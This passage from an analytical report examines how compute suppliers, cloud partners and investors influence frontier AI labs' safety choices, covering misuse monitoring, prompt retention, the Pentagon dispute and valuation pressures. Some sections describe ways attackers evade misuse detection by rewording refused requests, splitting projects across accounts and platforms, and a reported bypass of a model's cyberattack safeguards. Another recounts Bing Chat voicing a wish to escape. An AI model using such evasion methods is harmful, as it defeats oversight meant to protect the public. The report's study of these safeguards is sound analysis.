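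This restraint could weaken. SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 partly because it had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). But Anthropic now also rents part of Colossus 2, which SpaceX is more likely to want back because it trains its own models there. On the other hand, Musk has said that Anthropic may want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That is more than 30 times the capacity of Colossus 1, and supplying it would tie the two companies much more closely.

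There is no public sign that SpaceX has refused Anthropic capacity or demanded that Anthropic change its models, and the October rewrite of their agreement gave Anthropic more time. Still, Musk's post about harm is the most explicit public claim by a supplier that a frontier lab's access to computing power depends on how its AI behaves.

### Google and the queue for TPUs

Google rents its TPU chips to Anthropic and also uses them to develop its own Gemini models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic presents this as a risk and does not accuse Google of having done it.

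Google is itself short of computing power. It agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX for about $920 million a month, Begeek reported. Published accounts of Google's contract with Anthropic cover spending and termination but not who gets chips first. In a shortage, Google might give Gemini priority without meaning to pressure Anthropic. Anthropic might not know whether a delivery was late because of a construction problem or because Google had decided in its own favour.

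Google has financial reasons to deliver computing power to Anthropic, because Anthropic pays only for capacity it receives and Google owns about 13% of the company. But the stake is a fairly weak safeguard. If a delay reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, Google would lose about $1.3 billion on its shares, as well as the rent for the undelivered capacity. Google could still profit from the delay if Gemini gained more than that.

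In 2025, SemiAnalysis believed that Google Cloud was handling most of Anthropic's inference (running finished models for customers). Anthropic has since signed large contracts with other suppliers, which makes it less dependent on Google if it can move that work to them.

### Moving work between suppliers

Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips. The company says this took "years of significant investment". A lab that had always used one kind of chip could not build similar software in the few months' notice a supplier might give.

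Much of the difficulty of moving a model to different chips comes from kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a particular chip. Nvidia supplies many ready-made kernels for its own chips, but they do not run on TPUs or Trainium. Engineers have to replace them or use software that translates the model for the new hardware, then tune the result for speed. If the new chips have less memory or different connections, engineers also have to divide the model differently across them. They also have to check that the model's answers are still as good, because chips can round numbers slightly differently.

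A lab can move the work of serving customers more easily than it can move training. It runs many separate copies of a finished model, so once a version works on TPUs, the lab can shift customers to it gradually. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Moving it partway through means stopping, transferring the saved model and setting up the whole system again, so a lab would usually prefer to wait until the next run to switch. SpaceX had a similar problem with Colossus 1. It owned all the data centres involved, but slow connections and mismatched chips made them hard to use together.

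Having several suppliers and several kinds of chip therefore protects a lab quite well against a dispute with one company, but much less against a general shortage.

### Capacity that exists only on paper

A lab can't use the computing capacity it has contracted for until someone has financed the project, secured a site and electricity, installed the chips and tested the system, so it may have less spare capacity than its contracts imply. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that if suppliers cannot get financing, contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

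Some of its contracts show how this could happen. A $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building, and Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Another supplier, TeraWulf, is due to deliver a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky in stages across 2027 and 2028. SpaceX could therefore give notice well before much of the capacity that might replace its own is built.

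Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on the big cloud companies with a programme called Anthropic Direct. Anthropic leases chips for its exclusive use, while other companies find the land and power and run the buildings. This should make it harder for a competing supplier to prioritise its own models. But Anthropic will still rely on outside companies, including Broadcom, to deliver the equipment and keep the sites running.

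### Could suppliers enforce safety rules?

A supplier that can cut off a lab's computing power could also stop the lab from doing something dangerous. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving compute providers legal duties to help governments regulate frontier AI, much as banks help to detect money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, check what those customers told regulators and, in some cases, enforce the rules by restricting computing power.

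Providers already know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and some also track electricity use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues think this information is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model and to estimate how much computing the run took. It doesn't show what data the lab used or whether it ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing might eventually let a lab prove this without exposing its secrets.

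Under the proposal, a provider might refuse to run training above a certain size until the lab proved it had notified the government or received approval. It could also pause a suspicious job. Cutting off a whole customer is technically simple, but a provider cannot yet pick out and stop one dangerous model without seeing the customer's code or data. The US government would need new legal powers, and the paper calls for formal rules on when a provider must act and a way for labs to appeal.

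The most serious objection is that the supplier may not want to catch the lab breaking safety rules. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers and perhaps limits on the partnerships. The problem has grown since 2024. If Google cut off Anthropic for breaking a safety rule, it would lose rental income and reduce the value of a stake worth well over $100 billion. Few companies would do that without a legal duty and a real chance of punishment for ignoring it.

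A lab could also split a training run among several providers so that none of them saw its full size. The paper proposes setting the threshold just above the size of current models. A new generation typically needs about ten times as much computing, so a lab would need more than ten large providers to stay below the limit at each one, which would be very difficult. But labs now use several suppliers for ordinary reasons, so providers would still have to share information about their customers. Sharing it raises problems of confidentiality and competition law. Labs might also move their work to countries with looser rules, and smaller cloud companies might find the new duties hard to afford.

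The paper used President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as its main example of how such a system could begin. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the United States would now need a different legal basis.

Even without a law, suppliers can write safety conditions into their terms of service, which Heim and colleagues see as a possible form of self-regulation. Musk's post shows the risk of this approach, because he claimed the power to cut off a competitor for harming humanity but did not define harm or offer any appeal. A supplier could use such a power to stop a dangerous model, but could just as easily use it to get a better price or hold back a rival.

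## Do partners keep a lab's safeguards when they deploy its models?

Cloud companies also sell the labs' models and often take over much of the work of preventing misuse. When a lab trains a model to refuse certain requests, those refusals remain when a partner deploys it, but filters, monitoring and usage rules work only if someone runs and enforces them. AWS tells public-sector customers that refusals on its platform come from several layers, including the lab's training, the lab's usage policy and Amazon's own protections. A partner can make a model easier or harder to misuse than it is on the lab's own service by dropping or adding layers.

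### Resale, products and licences

The simplest arrangement is resale, in which a customer sends requests to the model through its cloud account and the cloud company bills the customer. Either the lab or the cloud company may run the service. Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock, and Google runs it on Google Cloud, whose marketplace was formerly called Vertex AI. On Microsoft's marketplace, Foundry, Anthropic runs Claude even when the servers belong to Microsoft. Microsoft calls Anthropic the "data processor", the company that handles prompts on the customer's behalf. Amazon's customers can choose between Bedrock, where Amazon holds any stored prompts, and a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic holds them, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

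A partner can also build a model into its own product, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat and Copilot. The partner then writes the instructions the model receives before each conversation, chooses extra filters and decides how long a conversation can last. Users agree to the partner's terms and may not know which lab made the model. Since January 2026, Microsoft's terms have covered the Claude models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with Anthropic acting as a subcontractor under what Microsoft calls its "oversight". Claude Fable 5, an optional preview in Copilot, is an exception. Microsoft warns that Anthropic controls how it stores and processes data for that model.

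A licence to the weights gives a partner the most freedom. Microsoft, whose licence to OpenAI's models lasts until 2032, can run them on its own servers. Any company with a model's weights is also technically able to retrain it to remove some of its refusals, even if its contract forbids this. The lab cannot see or switch off a copy on someone else's machines.

### Who watches for misuse

Microsoft does almost all the safety work for OpenAI's models on Azure and says that OpenAI does not receive customers' prompts. Microsoft's filters check each prompt and answer, and its software looks for signs of repeated abuse. If the software finds any, it may select a sample for review by another AI model and, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. Microsoft can then slow down or suspend the customer's account. Some customers can get permission to turn off data storage and human review, though automated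 checks may continue. Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human reviewers.

Amazon uses programs called classifiers to flag harmful requests. It keeps flagged requests to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days so that other software can examine them, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It doesn't do this for OpenAI's open-weight models, which a determined attacker could run privately anyway. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Amazon normally keeps all requests for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the flagged ones. It doesn't share the stored content with either lab. The stricter treatment of Claude seems to come from Anthropic, which requires human review as a condition of access.

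Google Cloud says that Google's monitoring systems enforce Anthropic's terms of service on its platform. Customers who want Fable 5 must accept those terms and a separate safety addendum from Google.

Anthropic keeps the most control on Microsoft Foundry. It reviews flagged content even when the model runs on Azure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. In that case, the prompts stay on Azure, but Anthropic's systems receive classifier scores, identifiers and usage data. On Foundry, Fable runs only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

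The table compares these arrangements with the labs' direct services. The entry on OpenAI's stored prompts comes from *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026).

| Service | Who sets the usage rules | Who monitors for misuse | Who holds stored prompts | Who can suspend a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's direct service | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, but it keeps none for approved businesses | OpenAI |
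| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models on AWS | OpenAI and Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
| Anthropic's direct service | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic and Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Anthropic and Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Claude on Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, on its own or Azure's servers | Anthropic; Microsoft controls the Azure account |

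These documents show who is responsible for each job, but not how well they do it. Two platforms could both promise to filter harmful requests but catch very different ones. The most direct test would be to send the same prohibited requests to the same model on every platform, with the default settings, and compare how many get through.

### The India test and Bing Chat

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint review process in 2021, run by the Deployment Safety Board. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or before a partner put it into a product. Microsoft said in 2023 that the board had reviewed models including GPT-4.

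In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them, against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their findings, which draw on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

Microsoft's 2023 statement does not necessarily contradict this, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the test in India began. Semafor noted at the time that Microsoft had not initially disclosed its testing in India or what it learned there.

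Microsoft launched Bing Chat more widely in February 2023. In a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot produced messages that gave its name as Sydney, declared love for him and described wanting to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had complained about its behaviour months earlier. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, Microsoft and OpenAI tried to reassure the public, and Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. In April, Microsoft (2023) confirmed in an account of its responsible-AI work on Bing that the product combined GPT-4 with Microsoft's own technology.

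If The New Yorker's account is right, the India test is the clearest known case of a partner skipping a safeguard it had agreed on with a lab. The two companies had a process for this situation, and the lab had given its opinion. The test also produced warnings that should have been useful, but similar problems appeared again in February. Microsoft either missed the complaints, failed to fix their cause or decided it could launch anyway.

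Bing Chat's behavior is weaker evidence about safeguards, because outsiders could not tell whether the fault was in OpenAI's model, in Microsoft's instructions or in the way the two worked together. Microsoft controlled the remedy, though, and could shorten conversations within days without OpenAI having to change the model.

### The complaint about Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who worked on AI products for retail customers, wrote to the FTC and Microsoft's board on March 6, 2024. He said that Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, too easily produced offensive and harmful pictures, sometimes in response to harmless requests. He had spent three months trying to get Microsoft to address the problem and had also met US Senate staff, according to the Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024) and The Durango Herald. Microsoft replied that it had "robust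 internal reporting channels" for investigating and fixing such problems. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but did not comment further.

Copilot Designer was based on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, so, as with Bing Chat, it is hard to tell whether Microsoft passed on a weakness in the model or lost a protection that OpenAI's version had. That depends on whether OpenAI's version produced the same pictures from the same requests. Either way, Microsoft chose to keep the product on sale while Jones, one of its engineers, was warning about it, and his account is good evidence that his complaints did not lead to changes he thought adequate.

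### The dispute over Claude's stored prompts

The most recent tension between safeguards and sales on partner platforms is over how long customers' prompts are kept. Many businesses use AI models with "zero data retention", which means the service does not store their prompts or the answers. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a restricted version, Mythos 5, and required 30 days of storage for both models on every platform.

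Anthropic argued that checking one request at a time misses some attacks. An attacker can reword a refused request hundreds of times until one version works, or spread a harmful project across many sessions and accounts so that each part looks innocent. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* points out that criminals also use logins stolen from legitimate companies, and that this is hard to detect without a record of unusual activity.

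Cloud customers objected at once to the terms for using Fable 5 on Amazon's Bedrock. They had to let Amazon send their prompts to Anthropic, where people might read some of them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Earlier Claude models on Bedrock had kept prompts inside AWS, which was partly why companies had approved Bedrock. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that the change removed Bedrock's main value as a neutral intermediary between customers and labs. Health companies worried that they would need a separate legal agreement with Anthropic before sending it patients' data.

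Microsoft sells Claude, but it limited its own employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's data retention policy for the model, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

Stored prompts carry legal risks too. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

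Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, also refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would expose the test's secret questions. The safety rule therefore made it harder for outsiders to measure what the model could do. Anthropic's prospectus discusses the retention problem, and Mowshowitz mentions it among the reasons for the company's difficult third quarter.

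### How the companies settled it

In August 2026, OpenAI promised approved business customers zero data retention with its most capable models. It also previewed a system for detecting misuse across many requests without letting its staff read them. Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, around the start of September. Willing described it as a retreat after businesses pushed back (*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, 2026).

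Under the new system, a customer can keep the 30 days of prompts in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans the prompts for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic developed the system with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers, and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn.

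Amazon has also changed how Bedrock handles Fable. By October, according to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's own staff were doing the human review that Anthropic required, and Amazon no longer shared customers' prompts with any lab. This restored the boundary that Bedrock's customers had wanted and kept the 30-day record.

Letting customers review their own warnings should work well against stolen logins, because the customer is the victim and wants to stop the thief, but much less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. Anthropic has some protection against this, since it controls which customers are eligible and can withdraw the arrangement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that the company's real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic.

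The transition is a more immediate weakness. Eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention until the new system is ready, and on Bedrock this lasts until December 31, 2026. Until then, there is no stored record of their requests to search for attacks spread over many requests, although Anthropic argued in June that finding such attacks required one. The exception is temporary and covers only approved customers, but it does loosen the June rule.

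Anthropic changed its plans after commercial pressure, which is fairly strong evidence of influence, but most of the documented pressure came from customers. OpenAI's offer must have added to that pressure. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that its rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt it. The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft had their own reasons to want a change, since they sell privacy as part of their service, but no public document shows any of them demanding one.

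European companies also find OpenAI's models on Azure easier to approve than Claude on Foundry, because Microsoft runs the OpenAI models. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude on Foundry because Anthropic handles the data and the data may be processed outside Europe. This arrangement lets Anthropic see most of its model's misuse, but it is also one of the hardest to sell.

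### Stricter partners and better monitors

Partners can also be more cautious than the lab. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot praised Hitler in posts on X, and days later the company released Grok 4. Microsoft had been preparing to offer the model on Azure but held it back for extensive safety testing, according to TechStory, and its testers reportedly found serious problems. Microsoft usually put OpenAI's models on Azure soon after release, so it seems to have treated the two labs differently. It had good reason to be careful after such a public scandal, and it had much less money invested in xAI's success.

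A cloud company may also be better placed than a lab to notice some kinds of misuse. It knows who pays for an account and what else the customer runs there. Amazon sells models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could notice a customer who sends a harmful request to one lab's model after the other lab's model has refused it. Neither lab could see that from its own records.

Amazon cannot see what a Bedrock user does on Google Cloud or on Anthropic's direct service. Anthropic can compare activity on its direct service with activity on Microsoft's Foundry, but it does not receive the prompts stored on Bedrock. An attacker who divides a project among platforms might therefore escape detection on all of them unless the companies share warnings. This gap matters a good deal for Anthropic because cloud marketplaces bring in about half of its revenue.

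Human review involves a similar trade-off. Amazon's reviewers may know more about suspicious cloud accounts, while Anthropic's know more about how people try to get around Claude's refusals. Moving review to Amazon protects customers' privacy but could improve or weaken detection, depending on how well Amazon trains its reviewers and how much Anthropic tells them.

### What a lab can enforce

Anthropic has attached safety conditions to its models on other companies' platforms. Its 30-day rule applies by default wherever it offers Fable, and Amazon blocks customers who have not agreed to human review. Customers who want zero retention for Claude on Bedrock need Anthropic's approval, even though Amazon holds the data.

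A lab may also be able to withdraw a model quickly. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic asked Amazon to end all users' access to both, citing a US export-control order. InfoQ reports that Amazon posted the notice the same day. Fable 5 later returned to sale. The case shows that a recall is practical, but the government order gave Amazon its own reason to comply, so a partner might not agree to a recall for safety reasons alone.

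Anthropic's main leverage over cloud companies is probably access to its next model. It released new versions of Fable in June, August and November, so a cloud company that lost access for breaking Anthropic's rules would soon be selling an outdated product. But cutting off a major marketplace would cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, so the threat is more believable for a serious violation than for a small one.

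OpenAI has less of this leverage over Microsoft, because Microsoft's licence already covers models that OpenAI has not yet built.

A contract is also hard to enforce if the lab cannot tell whether its partner has broken it. A lab can test the partner's filters by sending requests from an ordinary account, but it would need regular reports or a right to inspect the partner's records to learn whether the partner follows up on warnings or suspends the right customers. According to an answer on Microsoft's help site, the company's commercial agreements with Anthropic may contain further terms on data handling that are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has a right to inspect Microsoft's records.

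## Do investors' conditions and expected returns change safety decisions?

Investors can influence a lab long before a partner deploys its models, either by attaching conditions to their money or by paying a price for its shares that only fast growth will justify. The public conditions concern company structure, stock-market listings, revenue and computing capacity. None covers safety tests or release dates, though companies have kept parts of several contracts secret. Any effect on safety is therefore likely to be indirect.

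### Money tied to OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's October 2024 funding round and the 2025 investment by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, were both tied to a change in OpenAI's corporate structure. The nonprofit's board still had to approve the change, and Microsoft had to agree to it.

A condition like this can influence a decision even if the investor has no vote, especially if it comes with a deadline. For example, an investor might promise a lab $20 billion if it adopts a new structure by December 31, when the directors would like three more months to check whether the structure protects the lab's public purpose. They could take the time, but if other investors would supply only $15 billion, the lab would raise $5 billion less. Few boards would give up that much for a review that might change nothing.

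Deadlines also help people other than the investor. Managers who want the change can use the deadline to hurry doubtful directors, and may have asked for it themselves. A company whose consent the lab needs can hold out for better terms as the date approaches, as Microsoft was well placed to do in 2025.

OpenAI was already planning to restructure in September 2024, before the October round closed, so the conditions are weak evidence that investors changed its plans. The conditions probably made it more expensive for OpenAI to abandon the restructuring later.

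### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI

In February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". GeekWire reported that, under the contract Amazon filed with the US securities regulator, it could buy the remaining shares at any time but would have to buy them if OpenAI listed on the stock market or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. Amazon would have five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event.

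The public version of the contract leaves out how that event is defined, what would end Amazon's obligation, what would count as a serious breach, and which conditions had to be met before Amazon bought more shares. The obligation would lapse at the end of 2028, or sooner if a separate, unpublished collaboration agreement ended.

During negotiations, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. The filing confirmed the condition about going public. Altman's remark to CNBC doesn't rule out the AGI condition. He said OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause, but the reported condition would have triggered a payment rather than ended the deal.

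Making $35 billion conditional on achieving AGI would have given OpenAI a bad incentive to reach the milestone quickly and to count a doubtful result as success.

Amazon paid OpenAI early. Its quarterly report of July 31 showed payments of $15 billion, $13.7 billion and $21.3 billion, according to *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* from the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had met neither condition, which were listing its shares and making a major technical breakthrough, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April.

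If that is right, Amazon cared more about being able to sell OpenAI's models than about whether OpenAI listed its shares or reached a milestone. Amazon's money gave OpenAI a strong reason to end Microsoft's exclusivity, although OpenAI had its own reasons to want more sellers. This commercial change had no obvious effect on safety. Amazon's early payment also relieved some pressure on OpenAI, which no longer has to meet either condition to get the money. Anthropic still has to meet revenue or capacity conditions for some of its promised financing.

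### How much growth does a valuation require?

In May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, or 20.5 times its annualised revenue of $47 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). For an investor who paid that price to earn 15% a year for five years, Anthropic would have to be worth about $1.94 trillion in 2031. Investors usually pay less for each dollar of revenue once growth slows. If they pay ten times revenue in 2031, Anthropic would need revenue of $194 billion, a little over four times its level in May, which would require growth of 33% a year.

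If a safety pause kept revenue flat for the first six months, revenue would have to grow by 37% a year for the rest of the period. If the pause lasted a full year, revenue would then have to grow by 43% a year.

The required growth is less daunting than the valuation suggests. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, so an investor who bought in May could tolerate a fairly long delay and still earn a good return. Someone who paid twice as much for the shares would need twice the revenue for the same return. The calculation ignores any new shares Anthropic issues, which would dilute existing shares and raise the growth required.

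Nobody has promised investors the return they expect, and they can't demand it. Disappointing them hurts a lab mostly by lowering its share price, which reduces the wealth of the people who decide when a model is ready. Anthropic's founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth, which should make them a little less motivated to protect the share price.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI's original structure capped its early investors' profits and entitled its nonprofit to anything above the cap. Such a cap can make investors more cautious. For example, an investor whose return is capped at $10 billion might choose between a careful strategy that is certain to earn that amount and a reckless one that has a 20% chance of earning $100 billion and otherwise earns nothing. The reckless strategy would earn the investor an average of $2 billion with the cap and $20 billion without it, which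 is twice as much as the careful one.

The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps, so investors now gain from every additional dollar of profit. In principle this makes very risky bets more attractive to them.

Ending the caps has probably had little practical effect so far. A cap gives investors less reason to push for growth only if they expect to reach it, and OpenAI was still losing money. No public document connects the end of the caps to a particular safety decision. Their loss matters more if OpenAI builds AGI and earns enormous profits, which is the situation the caps were meant for.

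### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense tested whether a lab would keep limits on the use of its model when doing so put its business at risk. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance in the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

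Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading labs to allow "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations. Anthropic objected because a use can be legal and still cross one of its two lines. A court later released emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. According to Constantin's *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (2026), they show that the two sides were fighting over these guardrails, not access to the models.

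The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27, 2026, to accept its final demand. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* that Amodei said a day before the deadline that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to it. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

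Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth about four days of its revenue in early 2026. The label was a much bigger threat, because a broad ban could have forced companies that do some work for the Pentagon to choose between Anthropic and the US military. Those companies include many large businesses, as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose marketplaces bring in about half of Anthropic's revenue.

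### What Anthropic's backers did

Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reported on March 4 that most of Anthropic's well-known backers had kept quiet in public. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had recently met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. When Anthropic came up, Jassy declined to take its side, according to the Semafor report cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, but it also had its own government business to protect.

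Amazon did support Anthropic indirectly. On the day of the Semafor report, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI sent a letter expressing concern about the designation, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Complaining through a joint letter is safer for a government contractor than confronting the defence secretary alone.

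Investors were more active in private. Amodei discussed the dispute with Jassy and other major backers. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq spoke to Anthropic's executives, and Reuters reported that they also talked to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors contacted people they knew in the Trump administration. They were mainly trying to prevent a ban on Claude across all Pentagon contractors. Fortune found that some investors disliked Amodei's hard line but disagreed about how much harm the dispute would do.

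This is good evidence that investors wanted the fight to end, but weaker evidence that they pressed Anthropic to give up its limits. Either side could have conceded something in a deal, and the private conversations may have been blunter than reported. No public account describes an investor threatening to withhold money. Anthropic's refusal also didn't stop it from raising money. In April, Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion, and in May Anthropic raised $65 billion.

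Anthropic softened its tone. On March 6, Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) mocked how meekly the company was now addressing the Pentagon. But there is no public sign that Anthropic gave up either limit, and it challenged the government in court.

Anthropic kept two specific limits despite pressure from the government and unease among investors. This is strong evidence that a lab's leaders can resist such pressure when they care enough. It is weaker evidence that they would make decisions that cost more, such as holding back a new model for months, because the limits did not stop Anthropic from selling to ordinary businesses. Its revenue grew very quickly after the dispute.

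### Where the lawsuits stand

The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

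On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

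On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the Pentagon did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expected the full court to grant the rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

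The September ruling could affect other labs too. If it stands, a lab's ability to build limits into its model can count as a security risk, which makes such limits riskier for any lab that wants government work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic also says in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

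### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Amazon had more effect on Anthropic in June, when it helped set off the government order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's researchers were testing the new model when they found a way around its protections against helping with cyberattacks. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On June 11, Jassy mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

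The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw its models. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic treated this as a de facto ban and withdrew Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5.

Amazon, a strategic investor, contributed to the withdrawal of a frontier model, which was a move toward more caution. It did so through the government, not through any right it held as a shareholder. There is no sign that Jassy asked for a ban. People familiar with Amazon said he had stressed that other labs' models worried him too, though these people had an obvious reason to present him well. Other technology leaders also raised concerns that week, according to a Reuters source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026).

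Amazon's motives were probably mixed. It stood to lose money if Anthropic's value fell, and it was selling Fable 5, but it also builds competing models and runs systems that hackers might attack. The administration had a separate dispute with Anthropic, so the same warning about another lab might have led to a fix without publicity.

### Why labs changed their safety policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened written safety commitments since 2025, and both blamed competition. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

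In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued.

Neither lab gave investors as a reason, but this is weak evidence that investors had no influence, because a company would be unlikely to admit that they did. Investors' interests are also hard to separate from competition here, since an investor's main worry about a pause is that customers will move to a rival.

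But competition explains these changes fairly well without any pressure from investors, and Anthropic's founders have always wanted to work at the frontier. Their own aims can therefore weaken a safety commitment as well as protect one. In the same month, they refused the Pentagon's demand and gave up the promise to pause even if other labs didn't. Investors' worries can't easily explain both decisions, because investors who wanted to avoid conflict would have preferred a deal with the Pentagon. The founders may have thought that the limits on military use were worth keeping but that it wasn't worth pausing alone.

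Commercial pressure is easier to see in Anthropic's retreat from mandatory storage of customers' prompts, but the documented demands came from customers. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects more such pressure. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), she asks whether American labs will rethink their guardrails as they compete with open Chinese models that refuse fewer requests.

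Fundraising records could help separate these causes by showing whether a lab weakened a safeguard shortly after an investor objected to it. If no rival had done anything new, the investor's objection would be the more likely explanation, but no such case is public.

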